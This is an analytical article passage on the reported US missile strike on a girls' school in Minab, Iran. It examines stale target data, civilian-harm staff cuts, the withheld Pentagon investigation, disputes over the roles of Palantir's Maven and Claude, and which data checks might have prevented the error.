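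CNN's sources said that users of the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly received alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency". Analysts had not managed to update everything before the war began. It is unclear whether the Minab entry carried its own alert or whether a general warning covered thousands of entries. Dismissing a warning about one building is a different mistake from ignoring a warning that appears so often that officers have learned to disregard it.

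The staff cuts removed people who might have noticed the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders left fewer than 20 civilian-harm specialists in the department. The team at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. If a basic check takes ten minutes, ten people working at the same time could check 1,000 targets in about 17 hours, while one person would need about 167 hours, or almost seven days without a break.

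### The unpublished investigation

An unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary assessment in March had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. An unnamed general from outside CENTCOM led it and sent the findings to CENTCOM in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays another CNN report. The head of CENTCOM said publicly on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

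In October, Bloomberg reported that top officials intended to withhold the Pentagon's report on the strike until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The elections took place on 3 November. On 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

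The US government had not formally accepted responsibility by June either. It had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base, according to Airwars. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and later promised to accept the investigation's result.

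### The dispute over AI's part

Many critics blamed AI in the first days after the strike. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign disagreed, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article published on 18 March. They said the base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list the United States had compiled over decades. AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was fixed and already on file.

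Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have prevented it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti's argument applies only to a system that searches the internet or compares new images with old ones. A model given only the old entry and an old picture would have had no more evidence of a problem than an analyst with the same material.

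Bloomberg's September account is less favourable to the software. Officials involved in the internal review cited outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates the finding, since AI was one of three causes cited. With Maven's help, staff reportedly built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some at CENTCOM expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag any problem with Minab.

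The two accounts are mostly compatible. Semafor's sources discussed how the school got onto the target list, while Bloomberg's also discussed why nobody removed it. People could have created the bad entry years before Maven existed and then relied on Maven to catch it. Bloomberg's account came later and draws on people involved in the review, which is a reason to give it more weight. But unnamed officials may have an interest in blaming a contractor's software, and people close to the programme may want to defend it.

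Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts conflict more sharply. Bloomberg's sources say that Maven failed to flag the old data, while CNN's say that the target-development platform did contain warnings. At least one account is incomplete if that platform was Maven, but if it was a separate program, the warnings may have been lost when the entry moved between the two. The published accounts don't identify the platform, so outsiders can't tell whether staff ignored the warnings or never saw them.

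The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is also uncertain. The Decoder reported that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Neither account establishes that Claude processed the Minab entry.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Adding the function isn't an admission of fault, but it does much of what some CENTCOM staff had believed Maven already did.

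A test with stale data before the war could have exposed this misunderstanding. Testers should now run one on the new function, since no public results show how many bad entries it catches or how often it flags good ones. If the tool that held the 2019 note is still unconnected, the function would not receive a similar correction today and so could not use it.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that the Pentagon, not AI, is to blame. Most of the reported facts fit that view. Officials left the analyst's tool unconnected, cut the civilian-harm teams and set the pace of the campaign. If CNN's sources are right, senior officers also ignored warnings. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

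Even if the Pentagon is to blame, Maven's design may also be at fault. The Pentagon bought the software and decided how to use it, so if the software lacked an alarm, that would be part of the Pentagon's failure. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm in their AI tools, "so they don't get them".

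### How each check would have treated the entry

The table gives the likely result of each check if the published accounts are broadly correct.

| Check | Likely result | Facts that are not public |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Pass the bad entry | None that would change the result |
| Spoofing checks | Pass the bad entry | None that would change the result |
| Fusion | Probably pass it | Which evidence supported the target, and where it came from |
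| Provenance dates | Flag it, if the date was that of the last observation | Which dates and warnings officers saw |
| Forward propagation of corrections | Flag it, if the 2019 note reached the database | How the note identified the site |
| Human review | Could go either way | Whether vetting took place, and with which pictures |

A signature would have confirmed that an authorised person wrote the entry and that nobody had changed it since. As far as the public record shows, both were true. The entry was wrong because nobody had updated it after the building became a school.

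Spoofing checks look for signs such as impossible movements or a false broadcast. A fixed building with accurate coordinates would not have triggered them. Even the military's standard assessment after a strike first checks whether the weapon hit its intended target. The Minab strike could have passed that check, because the error was in the choice of target.

Fusion would have helped only if some of the evidence was independent of the old entry. If the reviews all relied on that entry and the picture filed with it, they count as one source. More reviewers would not have helped if the picture was taken before the walls were built.

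A fusion system could even have rejected the correction. The 2019 note was a single report contradicting an entry that had stood for years. Software that rates sources by how well they agree with each other might have given the note a low weight, as with the lone thermal camera. A report that a target may be a school should therefore prompt a new observation, rather than just being weighed against the other sources.

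Checking dates would have been a better safeguard, provided the system used the date of the last observation rather than the last review. With a one-year age limit, a seven-year-old picture would have triggered a warning.

But an old database can trigger hundreds of warnings at once. If 600 of 1,000 targets exceed the limit and a full review takes two hours per target, 50 analysts need 24 working hours each. Spending ten minutes per target on a comparison with a current satellite picture would take each analyst only two hours. That comparison could have been enough at Minab, where the school's separate entrance and playground markings were visible from above. It would be less useful for a school in an ordinary office block, so analysts should also search maps and business listings.

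According to Albergotti, human reviewers would have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, common practice was to request a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one. For fixed targets, it would be better for software to compare images of every site first and for people to then examine the sites that had changed.

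### The 2019 correction

The analyst's note is the strongest evidence that better data handling could have prevented the strike. Someone had apparently found the error six or seven years earlier, and the correction never reached the people who needed it. Provenance queries could not have found the note, because they follow recorded links and no link connected the note to the target entry.

The simplest remedy is to match records by location. Software can compare the coordinates of every new note with those of every target and flag any nearby pair for review. Even 100,000 notes and 10,000 targets require only a billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. Some matches would be false, particularly at a site like Minab, where a school stood beside a real military base. A person would have to decide which building the note described and split any entry that covered both.

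The same method could have helped after the strike, because the unconnected tool might also have held notes about other targets. CNN's sources said that CENTCOM allowed only a few officers to see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes. As of early July, military leaders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts re-examine all the intelligence about a strike. One source said this stage could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such an assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

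An army may have legitimate reasons to withhold a report while it considers disciplinary action, but they don't justify delaying corrections to other target entries. CENTCOM could have sent commanders a list of entries to recheck without revealing who made which mistake. It is not publicly known whether it did.

### What human reviewers could have caught

US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step before strikes on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that CENTCOM reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting. If vetting approved the school, the process needs to be improved, and if CENTCOM skipped it, the first remedy is to make it compulsory.

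The staff who expected Maven to flag stale data showed a form of automation bias, though they relied on the absence of a warning rather than on a recommendation. A screen with no warning can mean that the software checked an entry and found no problem, or that it never checked. Maven should display these cases differently, for example by marking unchecked entries "age of intelligence not checked".

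The pace of the campaign made careful review harder. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this problem at a hearing in Washington in September. But pace only partly explains an error at a fixed site. The entry had been out of date since at least 2018, so staff had years to check it before the war began.

A commander could also have delayed this strike with relatively little risk, because a building can't move. The chance of losing a fixed target while waiting can be close to zero, compared with the 30 per cent assumed for the launcher. With the figures used earlier for a farmhouse that may hold a family, this raises the value of looking first from 0.50 to 0.76. Ships or people at a naval base can leave, which is a reason to strike them early, but that doesn't justify hitting a neighbouring building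 without looking at it.

### Priorities when no enemy deception is involved

None of the published accounts suggests that Iran tricked the United States into hitting the school. The failures they describe are old data, missing connections between databases, staff cuts and haste. Stronger signatures or better spoofing detectors would therefore not have protected the children at Minab. For fixed targets, an army should first make sure that its database entries are current and that corrections reach them.

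Current observations can also expose deliberate tampering. Suppose 11 of 1,000 target entries are wrong, ten through neglect and one because an intruder forged it. Signature checks can find at most the forged entry, and only if the intruder lacks a valid key. Comparing the entries with recent pictures could reveal all 11, because it works regardless of why an entry is wrong.

One strike can't establish how common neglect is compared with deception. Strikes on decoys may never appear in the news, because a missile that destroys a wooden launcher attracts less attention from investigators and reporters than one that kills more than 100 children. Iran reportedly used many decoys in the same war, so checks for spoofing and decoys remain essential for mobile targets.

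An enemy could also exploit the remedies for Minab. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps. If a label on a public map were enough to remove a target, an enemy could protect a missile store by labelling it a school. The label should instead pause the strike until someone has checked the site using a recent image or another independent source.
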